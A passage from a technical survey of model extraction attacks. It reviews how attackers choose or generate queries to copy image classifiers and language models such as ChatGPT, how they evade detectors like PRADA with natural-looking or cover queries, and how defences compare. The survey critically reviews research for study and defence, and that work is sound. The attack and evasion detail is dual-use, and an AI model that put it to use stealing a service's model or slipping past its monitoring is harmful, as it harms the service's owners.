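| Objects (9 classes) | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| Crosswalks in satellite images (2 classes) | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.8% |

Some of the "unrelated" pictures were related to the second task, because its classes were those of CIFAR-10 without the frogs, and ImageNet has many cats, dogs and trucks. A fairer test is the facial-expression task, where a surrogate trained on 65,660 related pictures was as good as one trained on 3.42 million unrelated ones, 52 times as many. However, many of the 65,660 were altered copies of a smaller number of photographs, and sending them produces the near-identical pairs that some stream detectors count.

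Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied a live service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. One of its two versions searched each picture for faces before judging their expressions, while the cheaper one relied on the customer to locate the face. The researchers used the cheaper version and marked each whole picture as a face, so the service answered all 3.42 million queries, including pictures without any face. The queries cost $342 and took almost four days.

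On the test faces, the API scored 35.1% and the copy 34.1%, which Correia-Silva and colleagues present as 97.3% of the target's performance. The close scores are weak evidence of a good copy, because two classifiers that each misread about two faces in three can easily misread different ones. The paper doesn't report how often the two agree.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) copied a live face-analysis API that searched each picture for faces and returned probabilities for each one it found. A picture without a face wasted a query, so they sent only faces, either from a public collection of celebrity photographs or cropped from OpenImages. Their copies reached 76% to 82% of the API's accuracy for $30 in queries. The API would have returned no probabilities for most of the *Copycat CNN* pictures, but an attacker could get accepted queries by cropping faces from public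 photographs.

### Choosing queries from a public pool

In their main experiments, Orekondy and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. The attacker receives the target's probability for every class, has a large pool of photographs, and starts the surrogate from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The random version of the attack picks photographs at random from the pool, which may waste queries, for example by sending many photographs of dogs to a bird classifier.

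The adaptive version learns which parts of the pool are useful. It groups the pictures by the pool's own categories, such as "indigo bunting" or "refrigerator", and gives each category $z$ a score $H(z)$. It then repeatedly draws a category, sends some of its pictures, computes a reward $r$ from the answers and updates the score:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{H(z')}}, \qquad H(z)\leftarrow H(z)+\alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,\big(1-\pi(z)\big).$$

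Here $\pi(z)$ is the probability of drawing the category, $\bar r$ is the recent average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A category that earns more than the average comes up more often. (The full method arranges the categories in a tree and draws a branch at each level.)

One reward is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. If a picture of a bunting gets 0.80 for one species and 0.10 for the next, the reward is 0.70, whereas a picture of a refrigerator whose top two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.07 earns 0.01. A second reward favours variety in the target's answers, and a third favours pictures that the surrogate still gets wrong. The first reward also steers the attacker towards pictures about which the target is confident, and a filter based on maximum softmax probability accepts those pictures. Orekondy and colleagues did not study this side effect.

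Atli and colleagues, whose input filter was described earlier, repeated the random version with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category. The table gives the accuracies from both papers when ImageNet was the pool.

| Target's task | Original: target | Copy, random (60,000 queries) | Copy, adaptive (60,000 queries) | Reproduction: target | Copy, random (100,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
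| 256 kinds of object (Caltech-256) | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Eye disease from retina images | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | – | – | – | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | – | – | – | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The traffic-sign result is surprising because ImageNet has no category for German traffic signs. The target gives every photograph some mixture of sign probabilities, so a varied pool shows how it responds to many shapes, colours and textures. The target also responds to noise this way, but photographs activate a network's filters much more like real signs do.

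Adaptive selection helped most when the pool also contained the target's own training images. With that pool, the bird copy reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. With ImageNet alone, the gains were small and the retina copy got worse, although Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all targets.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, dropped two of these assumptions. Their attacker needs no categories for the pool and receives only labels. The attack sends a small random batch, trains a surrogate on the answers, runs it on the rest of the pool and uses its predictions to choose the next batch. Pal and colleagues compared several rules for choosing:

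- **Uncertainty** picks the pictures with the highest entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, where $q_k$ are the surrogate's probabilities.
- **K-center** picks pictures whose predicted probabilities lie furthest from those of everything already sent.
- **DFAL** (DeepFool-based active learning) picks pictures that need only a tiny alteration to change the surrogate's answer. The attacker computes the alteration privately and sends the unaltered original.
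- A combined rule uses DFAL to make a shortlist and K-center to remove redundant pictures from it.

The image pool was a reduced ImageNet of 120,000 pictures, and the text pool was 89,000 passages from Wikipedia, which Krishna and colleagues had also used as queries. The figures below show the copy's agreement with the target on the target's own test data.

| Target's task | 100,000 noise queries | 30,000 random from pool | 30,000, best rule | Whole pool |
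|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20.6% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 45.5% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 93.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 75.8% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 53.2% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 35.5% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.1% |

Replacing noise with natural data mattered far more than how the attacker selected the natural data. The best selection rule beat random choice by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, but an attacker can't know beforehand which rule will work best. With 10,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 target, the combined rule did worse than random choice.

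The uncertainty rule did worse than random choice in six of 15 image tests. Orekondy and colleagues also found that rewarding uncertainty worked poorly. Their explanation is that a target's prediction for a picture is often uncertain because the picture is irrelevant to the target's task. In ordinary active learning, by contrast, the whole pool concerns the task, and the uncertain examples are usually the instructive ones.

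Pal and colleagues could send 30,000 queries without triggering PRADA, a detector that tests the distances between an account's queries, because every query was an unaltered picture. In the same tests, PRADA stopped Papernot and colleagues' attack, which uses altered images, after 210 to 710 queries.

### When natural photographs teach little

The pool has to be varied. Atli and colleagues also attacked their four other targets using only retina images, and the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Retina images are natural data but look much alike, so they exercise a bird or sign classifier in only a few ways.

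Even ImageNet covers some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 target rarely labeled ImageNet pictures "horse" or "deer", and the copy's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on horses and 11 on deer, compared with two on cars. Noise produces a more extreme version of the same imbalance.

The detail of the answers matters too. In another test, Atli and colleagues compared copies trained on full probabilities with copies trained on labels alone:

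| Target's task | Classes | Full probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Birds | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |

Most ImageNet photographs show no bird, so naming a single species for a photograph of a bicycle is close to arbitrary, whereas full probabilities cover all 200 species. Atli and colleagues relate the loss to the number of classes. This fits the two targets with the most classes, but CIFAR-10, with ten classes, lost 17.5 points, while the signs, with 43, lost less than one. The copies with full probabilities also did worse here than in the main reproduction (54.8% instead of 70.9% for birds), and the paper doesn't explain why, so the comparison within each row is more reliable than the absolute figures.

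Orekondy and colleagues found a smaller loss. Their copy of a Caltech-256 target kept 76% to 84% of its accuracy when it received only labels, 91% with the two highest probabilities, and 96% with the top five. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals lowered accuracy by about 1%. Atli and colleagues expect attacks to be weaker against commercial services that return only the top 10 or 20 of thousands of labels. The top-five result makes that doubtful, at least for targets with a few hundred classes.

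In the main reproduction by Atli and colleagues, the targets and surrogates started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the queries also came from ImageNet. When they instead trained a small five-layer traffic-sign target from scratch, it scored 91.5%, but its surrogate scored only 54.5%. A similar CIFAR-10 target scored 84.5% and its surrogate 61.4%. Switching to a different pretrained architecture for the surrogates raised their scores by only two or three points.

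Small networks can still be copied. Two models whose accuracies differ by 37 points can agree on at most 63% of inputs, yet Pal and colleagues reached 93.7% agreement with their own small traffic-sign network, using ImageNet pictures and labels alone. Their surrogate had the same small design as the target, but agreement on signs stayed above 80% even when the two had different depths.

A mismatch in pretraining may therefore matter more than a mismatch in size. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) support this with the opposite case in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained 180 surrogates against each of three CIFAR-10 targets, using labels only, and found that a surrogate trained from scratch copied a target trained from scratch better than a pretrained surrogate did. They conclude that attackers should match the surrogate's architecture to the complexity of their data, and that the target's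 complexity matters less than earlier papers assumed.

They also found that more accurate targets are easier to copy closely, because surrogates reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. This effect is probably too small to explain the failure against the five-layer network, which was only 6.6 points less accurate than the pretrained target.

### Photographs of the right subject

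An attacker who knows what the service does can collect the kind of pictures its customers submit. Atli and colleagues argue that this defeats their own filter and every other test for out-of-distribution inputs. If the attacker's pictures come from the same distribution as the customers', a filter that accepts 95% of the customers' queries will also accept 95% of the attacker's, however sophisticated its score. They add that public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled data on almost any subject, so a service shouldn't assume that attackers lack it.

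The first part of this argument follows logically if the two distributions are the same, but pictures of the same subject can differ in camera, background or sharpness. Yao and colleagues' detector caught 80% of batches of 50 pictures from CINIC-10, although CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. This result seems to count against Atli and colleagues, who reason about related data without testing a copy made from it.

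However, the honest customers in that test all sent pictures from CIFAR-10. The detector may have learned to recognise that collection, and Atli and colleagues note that benchmark collections often have a recognisable look. A real service's customers use many different cameras, so if it refuses signs photographed in an unfamiliar way, it also refuses an honest customer who buys a new camera. The argument is therefore strong for services with varied customers and weaker where all honest inputs come from nearly identical equipment, such as one model of retina scanner.

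In the extreme case, the attacker is an existing customer. The dashboard-camera maker from the first example already sends photographs of real signs and receives the answers. If it stores both, it gradually builds a transfer set without sending any extra queries. No test of its inputs could reveal this, because the camera maker does nothing hostile until it later trains a surrogate on the stored data, using its own computers.

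Related data also makes each query more useful, as the facial expressions showed. Oliynyk and colleagues found CINIC-10 highly effective as related data, although its pictures are more complex than CIFAR-10's. Their attacks generally worked better when the attacker's data was more complex than the target's training data, and worse when it was simpler. Attackers with simpler data also tended to overestimate their success, presumably because they tested the surrogate on their own easy pictures.

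Yet researchers have rarely studied this attacker. Of the 44 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues counted, 18% used related data, 49% used unrelated photographs and 33% used the target's original data (some papers used several kinds). Papers in the last group give attackers data that most would not have. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs the adaptive version of *Knockoff Nets*, but gives the attacker a fifth of each dataset and trains the target on another three fifths. The attacker's queries are therefore in-distribution, and the experiment cannot show how hard they would be to collect.

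### A copy or a labelling service

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that when an attacker already has the right data, the target is mainly a "labelling oracle", which saves the attacker the work of labelling and reveals little else. They trained surrogates on part of the target's own training set, using three kinds of answer: the target's full probabilities, its labels alone, and the true labels that people had assigned. On CIFAR-10 and on the sentence-comparison task MNLI, the three surrogates were nearly equally accurate and learned equally fast.

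The surrogate's accuracy depended largely on how much related data the attacker had. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the surrogate reached 79.2% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.1%. The target's accuracy was 95.5%. Adding unrelated queries raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it.

Shafran and colleagues then changed the target to give consistent but invented answers whenever its confidence was low. This removed most of the benefit of unrelated queries, and some surrogates did worse than those trained only on the related data. Nonsense and Wikipedia queries to the MNLI target kept more of their benefit because they resemble real MNLI text more closely.

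To decide whether copying pays, Shafran and colleagues compare costs. If the company labels $n$ inputs at a price $\ell$ each and collects them at a price $c$, and the attacker sends $n_a$ queries at a price $\ell_a$ with collection cost $c_a$, copying is cheaper when

$$n_a(\ell_a + c_a) < n(\ell + c).$$

They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures costs $2,000 to $2,400, assuming the pictures are free to collect. A data-free attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who needs only 3,000 related pictures could pay up to $0.80 per query. They conclude from these calculations that the literature often exaggerates the practical threat.

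Orekondy and colleagues report API prices of $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, so labels for 60,000 pictures would cost $60 to $120. That is at least 16 times cheaper than paying people to label them, and an input filter cannot stop an attacker who has related data. For CIFAR-10 the saving is too small to justify much effort, but a service that sells labels this cheaply still loses something it paid for.

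The experiment is also weak because Shafran and colleagues queried the target with its own training pictures. A network usually gives those the labels it was taught, so the target's answers and the true labels were bound to be similar. In *Copycat CNN*, the related pictures came from other collections, and the target's answers trained a better surrogate than the correct labels on all three tasks, by 7.9 points for objects. Heavily altered pictures in the training set complicate that comparison, because they kept their original labels in the comparison model even if the alteration had made the object hard to recognise.

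Shafran and colleagues found that full probabilities help when the attacker has little related data. Pal and colleagues saw the same with 10,000 unrelated pictures, where probabilities raised agreement from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on signs. Attackers who send unrelated queries thus depend much more on detailed and truthful answers than those who send related ones. A service can make unrelated photographs much less useful by withholding probabilities or misleading senders of OOD inputs, but this would hardly affect an attacker with related pictures.

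The objection also applies only to attackers who want an accurate model. An attacker who uses a copy to find inputs that fool the original needs the copy to make the same mistakes, and correctly labelled pictures don't show what those mistakes are.

### Where collecting data is expensive

Medical images are the usual example of data that outsiders cannot get, and the retina target partly fits that description. A copy made with unrelated photographs reached only three quarters of the target's accuracy, and the filter of Atli and colleagues caught almost all of those photographs. An attacker without scans would therefore have most queries rejected, and would gain little even if they were accepted.

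A hospital or company with an archive of unlabelled scans can get past the filter because its queries look like any other customer's. It lacks only the diagnoses, and Shafran and colleagues accept that a target may be the cheapest source of labels for medical data. The filter therefore fails to stop copying where copying saves the most money. If a specialist charges $2 to grade a scan, for example, grading 10,000 scans by hand costs $20,000, whereas a service that charged even 10 cents per scan would do it for $1,000.

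Some scans are also harder to get than others. The retina images in these experiments came from a public competition, so anyone could have downloaded tens of thousands of them. A rare disease may have no such collection, and an attacker might have to approach several hospitals for a few hundred scans.

None of these experiments used industrial images, but the same distinction should apply. An outsider would find it hard to collect pictures of cracked welds from inside a factory, while a competing manufacturer takes them every day. That competitor could plausibly be a customer. Its pictures show welds made by different machines and are taken with different cameras, so a filter strict enough to refuse them would probably turn away new customers too.

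## Generated queries that resemble real inputs

An attacker who can't collect real inputs, such as photographs of retinas or cracked welds, can use a public image generator already trained on huge collections of real pictures. In most data-free extraction, the generator starts untrained and has to learn everything from the target's answers. A pretrained generator can produce recognisable objects from the first query, so the attacker only has to find out which pictures are worth sending.

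A natural-looking image can still be out-of-distribution. For a classifier of retina scans, a photograph of a kitchen is out-of-distribution whether it is real or generated. An attacker can use an existing image generator to avoid sending noise, but this helps against an input filter only if the generator can also produce the kind of image the target model classifies.

### Searching a diffusion model

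Thesia and Suthar built their attack, DiMEx, on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise from a random starting point. They leave the model's weights unchanged and vary only that starting point, the latent vector, which consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The attack repeats five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a short list of numbers $\theta$ and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $A$ to get a latent vector $z^* = A\theta$. This reduces the search from 16,384 numbers to a few.
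2. Small random changes to $z^*$ give a "cloud" of similar latent vectors. The generator turns them into images, and the attacker sends these to the target.
3. The images and answers go into the transfer set.
4. The attacker computes how uncertain the target was about the image from $z^*$, using the entropy of its probabilities (the measure in Pal and colleagues' uncertainty rule).
5. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict the entropy for values of $\theta$ not yet tried, and the attacker uses these predictions to choose the next one.

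High entropy indicates that a picture is near a border between classes. If the target gives a picture probabilities of 0.50 for "3" and 0.50 for "8", the entropy is 0.69, but at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. The surrogate then learns from the cloud how small changes move a picture across the border.

The method doesn't explain how step 5 works in the main experiments, which assume a service that returns only labels. A label alone amounts to a probability of 1 for one class, so the entropy is zero for every picture and can't be used for the learning in step 5. An attacker could count how many different labels a cloud receives, but the paper doesn't describe this.

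### Results with few and many queries

The target models were ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the surrogates were smaller ResNet-18 networks. The table shows how often the two agreed when the service returned only labels. "Photographs" are ImageNet pictures sent with Knockoff Nets, and "untrained generator" is the data-free attack of Truong and colleagues.

| Target's task | Photographs, 2,000 queries | Untrained generator, 2,000 | DiMEx, 2,000 | Photographs, 100,000 queries | Untrained generator, 100,000 | DiMEx, 100,000 |
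|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.2% | 35.6% | 52.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 25.1% | 41.5% | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 42.1% | 38.2% | 55.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 41.5% | 12.4% | 45.2% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

With 2,000 queries, DiMEx led on every task. On house numbers it was 16.5 percentage points ahead of the untrained generator, but only 6.9 points ahead of ordinary photographs. With 100,000 queries, the untrained generator overtook it on three of the five tasks, and DiMEx came last on traffic signs. The early lead is also of limited use, since a surrogate with 52.1% agreement gives a different answer from the target model for nearly half of all house numbers.

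When the service returned probabilities instead of labels alone, DiMEx's agreement after 2,000 queries rose by 8 to 17 points, compared with 4 to 9 for the other two attacks. We would expect this if the search needs probabilities to work properly. With labels alone, much of DiMEx's advantage may come from starting with a good generator. Comparing the search with random pictures from the same generator would settle the question, but the paper does not do this.

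The untrained generator's results are also much better than in other papers. It reached 62.3% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 label-only queries, whereas Rosenthal and colleagues' surrogate, described earlier, had 26.0% accuracy after 250,000. The pretrained targets may explain part of the difference. The table is therefore best read as a comparison within one set-up, and it doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

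Thesia and Suthar did not test the attack on medical or industrial images, although their case for data-free attacks rests on them. Stable Diffusion presumably learned from many pictures of animals, vehicles and street signs. Their tests don't show whether it can also generate useful retina scans or images of cracked welds, which an attacker without data would need.

### What the paper measured about evasion

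Thesia and Suthar argue that PRADA fails to detect DiMEx because the generated images look natural. But PRADA tests only the distances between an account's queries, and deliberately similar images might well produce an unusual pattern of distances. How similar the images are depends on the size of the random changes, which the paper does not state.

The only measurement is an "attack success rate" on CIFAR-10, which fell from 84.9% without a defence to 61.2% with PRADA. The paper doesn't define this rate, and 84.9% matches none of its agreement figures for DiMEx on CIFAR-10. It also doesn't report PRADA's detection or false alarm rate. The result suggests that PRADA hindered the attack without stopping it, so the claim of evasion is supported mainly by argument.

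A filter based on the target's confidence might work better against DiMEx, which searches for pictures the target is unsure about. Such a filter refuses these pictures, and adaptive misinformation gives false answers to them. The paper tested neither defence.

### Consensus and steady movement

Thesia and Suthar also propose a defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE). Its first check uses several small models, each trained on part of the target's training data. If too few of them give the same answer as the target, the service flags the query. The check relies on DiMEx fitting its pictures to the decision boundaries of one particular model, since other models have different boundaries. The small models might also give different answers for a photo of a sign half covered in snow, so this check can flag honest customers.

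The second check looks for steady movement. For each query, the service records the features $h_t$ and computes the step from the previous query, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. It then averages the cosine similarity of consecutive steps over a window of recent queries:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs of steps. $S$ is 1 if every step points in the same direction and −1 if every step reverses the last. A high value suggests that someone is refining queries towards a goal.

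Ordinary traffic should score about $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ if its queries are independent, as Thesia and Suthar assume. They expect about 0, as in a random walk, but a random walk has independent steps. Here the queries are independent, and consecutive steps share the query $h_t$ with opposite signs. If the features have total variance $V$, the product $v_t \cdot v_{t+1}$ averages $-V$ and each squared length averages $2V$, so with many features $S$ is close to $-V/2V = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. Intuitively, an unusual picture is normally followed by one closer to the average.

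This helps the defence because it widens the gap between ordinary traffic and steady movement. But the images within a DiMEx cloud also vary independently around a centre, so they should score about −½ too. Only the jumps between clouds could reveal a direction. The dashboard camera from earlier examples could cause false alarms, since its pictures may change steadily as the car approaches a sign.

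In the CIFAR-10 test, HSE did much better than PRADA:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost by ordinary users | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| HSE, consensus only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| HSE, movement only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| HSE, both | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

Reordering the queries would probably weaken the movement check, because $S$ depends on their order. Each new search point depends on earlier answers, which limits the reordering, but an attacker could still shuffle the queries within a cloud or interleave several searches. The paper did not test this. The consensus check does not depend on order, so if the movement check became useless, the success rate would presumably return to about 55%. A detector like that of Mei and colleagues, which compares the mean and spread of a window of recent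 queries with the training data, is also unaffected by reordering within that window.

### A generator trained on other subjects

Several years before DiMEx, *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) used a generator that was either already trained or trained on "proxy" images that had no classes in common with the target's task. It searches for images that the target classifies with high confidence, which is the opposite of DiMEx's goal.

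In an evolutionary search, the attacker picks a class and generates 30 pictures from random latent vectors. Each round, the attacker keeps the ten pictures whose probability for that class is closest to 1 and replaces the rest with 20 randomly altered copies of those ten. The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the squared error of the best picture's probabilities falls below 0.02, which requires a confidence of at least 86%. The surrogate then trains on the best picture.

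The finished pictures would pass most filters based on confidence, but the attacker also has to send the failed attempts. One training picture can take 230 queries, even if the attacker never sends the same picture twice. Bărbălău and colleagues put no limit on the number of queries and did not test a detector, though they suggest a service could recognise the search from the pattern of calls.

The search helped most when the proxy images were least suitable. The CIFAR-10 target had 82.5% accuracy, and the proxy images came from CIFAR-100:

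| Proxy classes | Surrogate trained on the proxy images themselves | Black-Box Ripper |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

(The score for 10 classes may be higher than the score for 40 because the researchers used a different type of generator for the two smallest sets.)

In another test, the target classified ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy. Using a generator trained only on celebrity faces, the attacker built a surrogate with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 57.3% without the search. A generator trained on cats and dogs raised the surrogate's accuracy to 71.6%.

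The target can be highly confident that a picture from that generator shows an animal that isn't there. One search for a squirrel monkey ended with a cat among leaves and branches, which the target called a squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. A search for a bald uakari, a monkey with a red face, produced a dog with a red stain for a snout, which the target called a bald uakari with 99.98% confidence. Bărbălău and colleagues attribute this to networks' reliance on texture. A confidence filter would accept both pictures, but a person would reject them, and so might a separate network trained to recognise monkeys. The surrogate still learned from such pictures, much as it can from unrelated photographs.

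### Records drawn from published statistics

For tables of numbers, an attacker can use published statistics instead of a trained generator. *First to Possess His Statistics* (Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows the mean and variance of each feature, such as blood pressure or age. The attacker draws each value from a normal distribution with those statistics and sends the resulting records as queries. If only the minimum and maximum are known, the attacker draws values uniformly between them, which worked less well.

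The value of the statistics depended on the number of features. On census records with 14 features and diabetes records with 9, random values did almost as well. On heart records with 279 features and 16 classes, the statistics helped considerably, and 1,900 queries produced a surrogate with about 59% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the target. The method failed on handwritten digits, where 37,500 queries gave only 35.4% accuracy, because the averages of individual pixels do not show how pixels combine into strokes.

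Records can be implausible in the same way. Suppose adults' heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10, and their weights average 70 kg with a standard deviation of 15. Two people are 190 cm tall, but one weighs 40 kg and the other 100 kg. Both are two standard deviations from the mean on each feature, so a check on each value separately treats them alike. But if height and weight have a correlation of 0.5, the Mahalanobis distance defined earlier is 16 for the first person and 5.3 for the second. A service could therefore flag many such records by checking how features vary together, although Tasumi and colleagues did not test any detector.

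Most of the experiments took their statistics from a held-out part of the same dataset, which is generous to the attacker. A more realistic experiment used medical publications to copy the diabetes model. The publications provided statistics for five of the eight features, including realistic blood-pressure and glucose values, but all of them came from patients with diabetes. The other three features were filled in at random. The surrogate's accuracy fell by about 15 points and its agreement with the original model by about 30. It recognised every patient with diabetes but also wrongly diagnosed healthy people.

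### Prompts from templates and from earlier answers

Attackers can easily produce natural-looking text, since a template or a language model can supply any number of grammatical questions. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) inserted paragraphs and questions from SQuAD, the question-answering collection described earlier, into a fixed template. They told the model to give a short answer and the sentence that contained it, or "UNSURE" if it could not answer. They sent about 100,000 of these prompts to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and received 83,335 usable answers in 48 hours, for $50.

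The best surrogate gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT on 73% of test questions. Models that Birch and colleagues trained on SQuAD's own published answers had an exact agreement with ChatGPT at most about 10 percentage points lower, so most of the agreement came from learning the task. The attack mainly saved on labelling, which the researchers estimate would have cost $3,600 through an Amazon service. The attack also needed real questions, so only the wording around them was artificial.

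Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*. Their attacker starts with a few general prompts and extracts specialist terms from the answers. The attacker then uses four templates to write questions about what each term is, what types exist, what it does and what it belongs to. For "anaphylaxis", one such question is "What are the major types or categories of anaphylaxis?" If an answer covers several topics, the attacker asks a follow-up question about each. The attacker also prioritizes questions that are hard for the surrogate, and asks the target to explain some of the surrogate's mistakes. *MapSteal* (2026) also uses each answer to generate further questions, and spreads them over a fixed set of starting topics.

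Li and colleagues' method used 500 question-answer pairs from ChatGPT-4.1 to raise a small public model's score on medical exam questions from 49.0% to 62.0%, closing about half the gap to the target's 75.5%. On a test about statements by the US central bank, the score rose from 41.0% to 54.0%, while the target scored 67.1%. With the same number of queries, their version of Model Leeching reached 58.1% on the medical questions and 48.5% on the central bank test, but it slightly outperformed their method on a chemistry task.

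Text queries also need to be on the right subject. *Let Them Steal* (2026) separates knowledge that improves a copy at the target's task from knowledge that helps little or not at all. A well-formed question about grammar may get a correct answer, but it won't make a copy of a medical model better at medicine. The paper uses this distinction to design a honeypot, a trap that exploits the attacker's interest in knowledge of little value.

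Detectors can still catch naturally worded queries if they are asked in a repetitive way. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Li and colleagues' method with 1,000 queries. Three starting questions led to 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups. SEAT, which looks for near-identical queries, and MMD, which compares the distribution of a batch with that of ordinary traffic, both flagged all 20 batches of 50 queries. A third detector, PRADA, flagged none. When the attacker instead took questions from a fixed collection of user prompts and public test questions, no detector flagged more than one batch in 20.

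MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but Liu and colleagues tested them on only four ordinary batches. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of ordinary batches would still pass this test about one time in three. The researchers also switched off the part of the attack that puts difficult questions first, so the full version might produce a different pattern.

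## Mixing attack queries with ordinary ones

A stream detector evaluates queries as a group, so an attacker can try to evade it by changing the mixture. The attacker can add cover queries, which are ordinary-looking queries sent only to make the traffic look normal, but these use up the query budget. Alternatively, the attacker can choose attack queries that resemble normal traffic, though this may give the surrogate poorer training data.

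### Cover queries against a decision tree

*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) tested cover queries against a defence for decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of simple questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000. Each path ends in a leaf, a box-shaped region where every input gets the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues copied such trees by using a halving search to find the edges of every leaf, so the later queries in each search lie very close to an edge.

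The defence comes from digital watermarking, where attackers trying to remove a hidden mark from an image also have to probe for a boundary. The service draws a margin along every edge, covering the strip where few training records lie. For each leaf, it computes the share of queries that fall inside the margin, and raises an alarm when the average over all leaves exceeds 30%. Simulated honest users never exceeded 20% on any of the five datasets, though their records came from the same collections as the training data.

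The table shows how much of the tree the attacker recovered before the service blocked the account. In the last three columns, the attacker sent 40 cover queries for every attack query.

| Dataset (average number of leaves) | Attack queries without defence | Leaves recovered, no cover | Random cover | Cover from 10% of the training data | Cover from 50% of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
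| Iris flowers (5) | 108 | 9% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Car seats (13) | 871 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| Colleges (19) | 2,216 | 10% | 8% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange juice (59) | 4,804 | 20% | 48% | 46% | 100% |
| Wine (89) | 9,615 | 11% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

Random cover queries, with each value drawn from the feature's permitted range, let the attacker recover the whole tree only for the smallest dataset. They did not help with the wine dataset, where the service blocked the attacker after roughly 910 attack queries instead of 978. By then the attacker had sent 37,406 queries in total.

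A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose every attack query falls inside a margin, and the attacker adds $k$ cover queries for each one, spread evenly over the leaves. If a share $h$ of the cover queries also falls inside margins, the service measures

$$\text{margin share} = \frac{1+kh}{1+k}.$$

With one cover query per attack query, the share is at least 50%, which is too high. This fits the experiments, where attackers using that ratio never exposed more than 30% of a tree, even with half the training data. With five cover queries per attack query, the share is 25% if $h$ is 10%, which passes, but 33% if $h$ is 20%, which does not. If $h$ is 30% or more, no number of cover queries brings the share below the limit. Random points are likely to have a high $h$, because the margins lie where real data is rare and random points fall there as readily as anywhere else. They also seldom land in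 small leaves, so those leaves keep a high share and raise the average.

Real records mostly fall outside the margins, but the attacker needs enough of them to reach every leaf. A tenth of the orange-juice training data is about 53 records, and the tree has 59 leaves. For wine, it is about 80 records for 89 leaves. Some leaves therefore received no real records to mask the attack queries, however often the attacker repeated the records.

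If an attacker sends 41 queries in total for every attack query, copying the full wine tree takes about 394,000 queries instead of 9,615. At the Google price that Tramèr and colleagues recorded, this raises the cost from $5 to $197, which few attackers would mind. Needing the training data is a bigger obstacle. An attacker who already has half of it could probably train a decent tree without sending any queries.

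Quiring and colleagues also tried returning random answers after an alarm instead of blocking the account. The attacker's search then kept finding edges that did not exist. When the researchers stopped it after a million queries, it had recovered no more of the tree than it had under blocking.

### The price of cover for image queries

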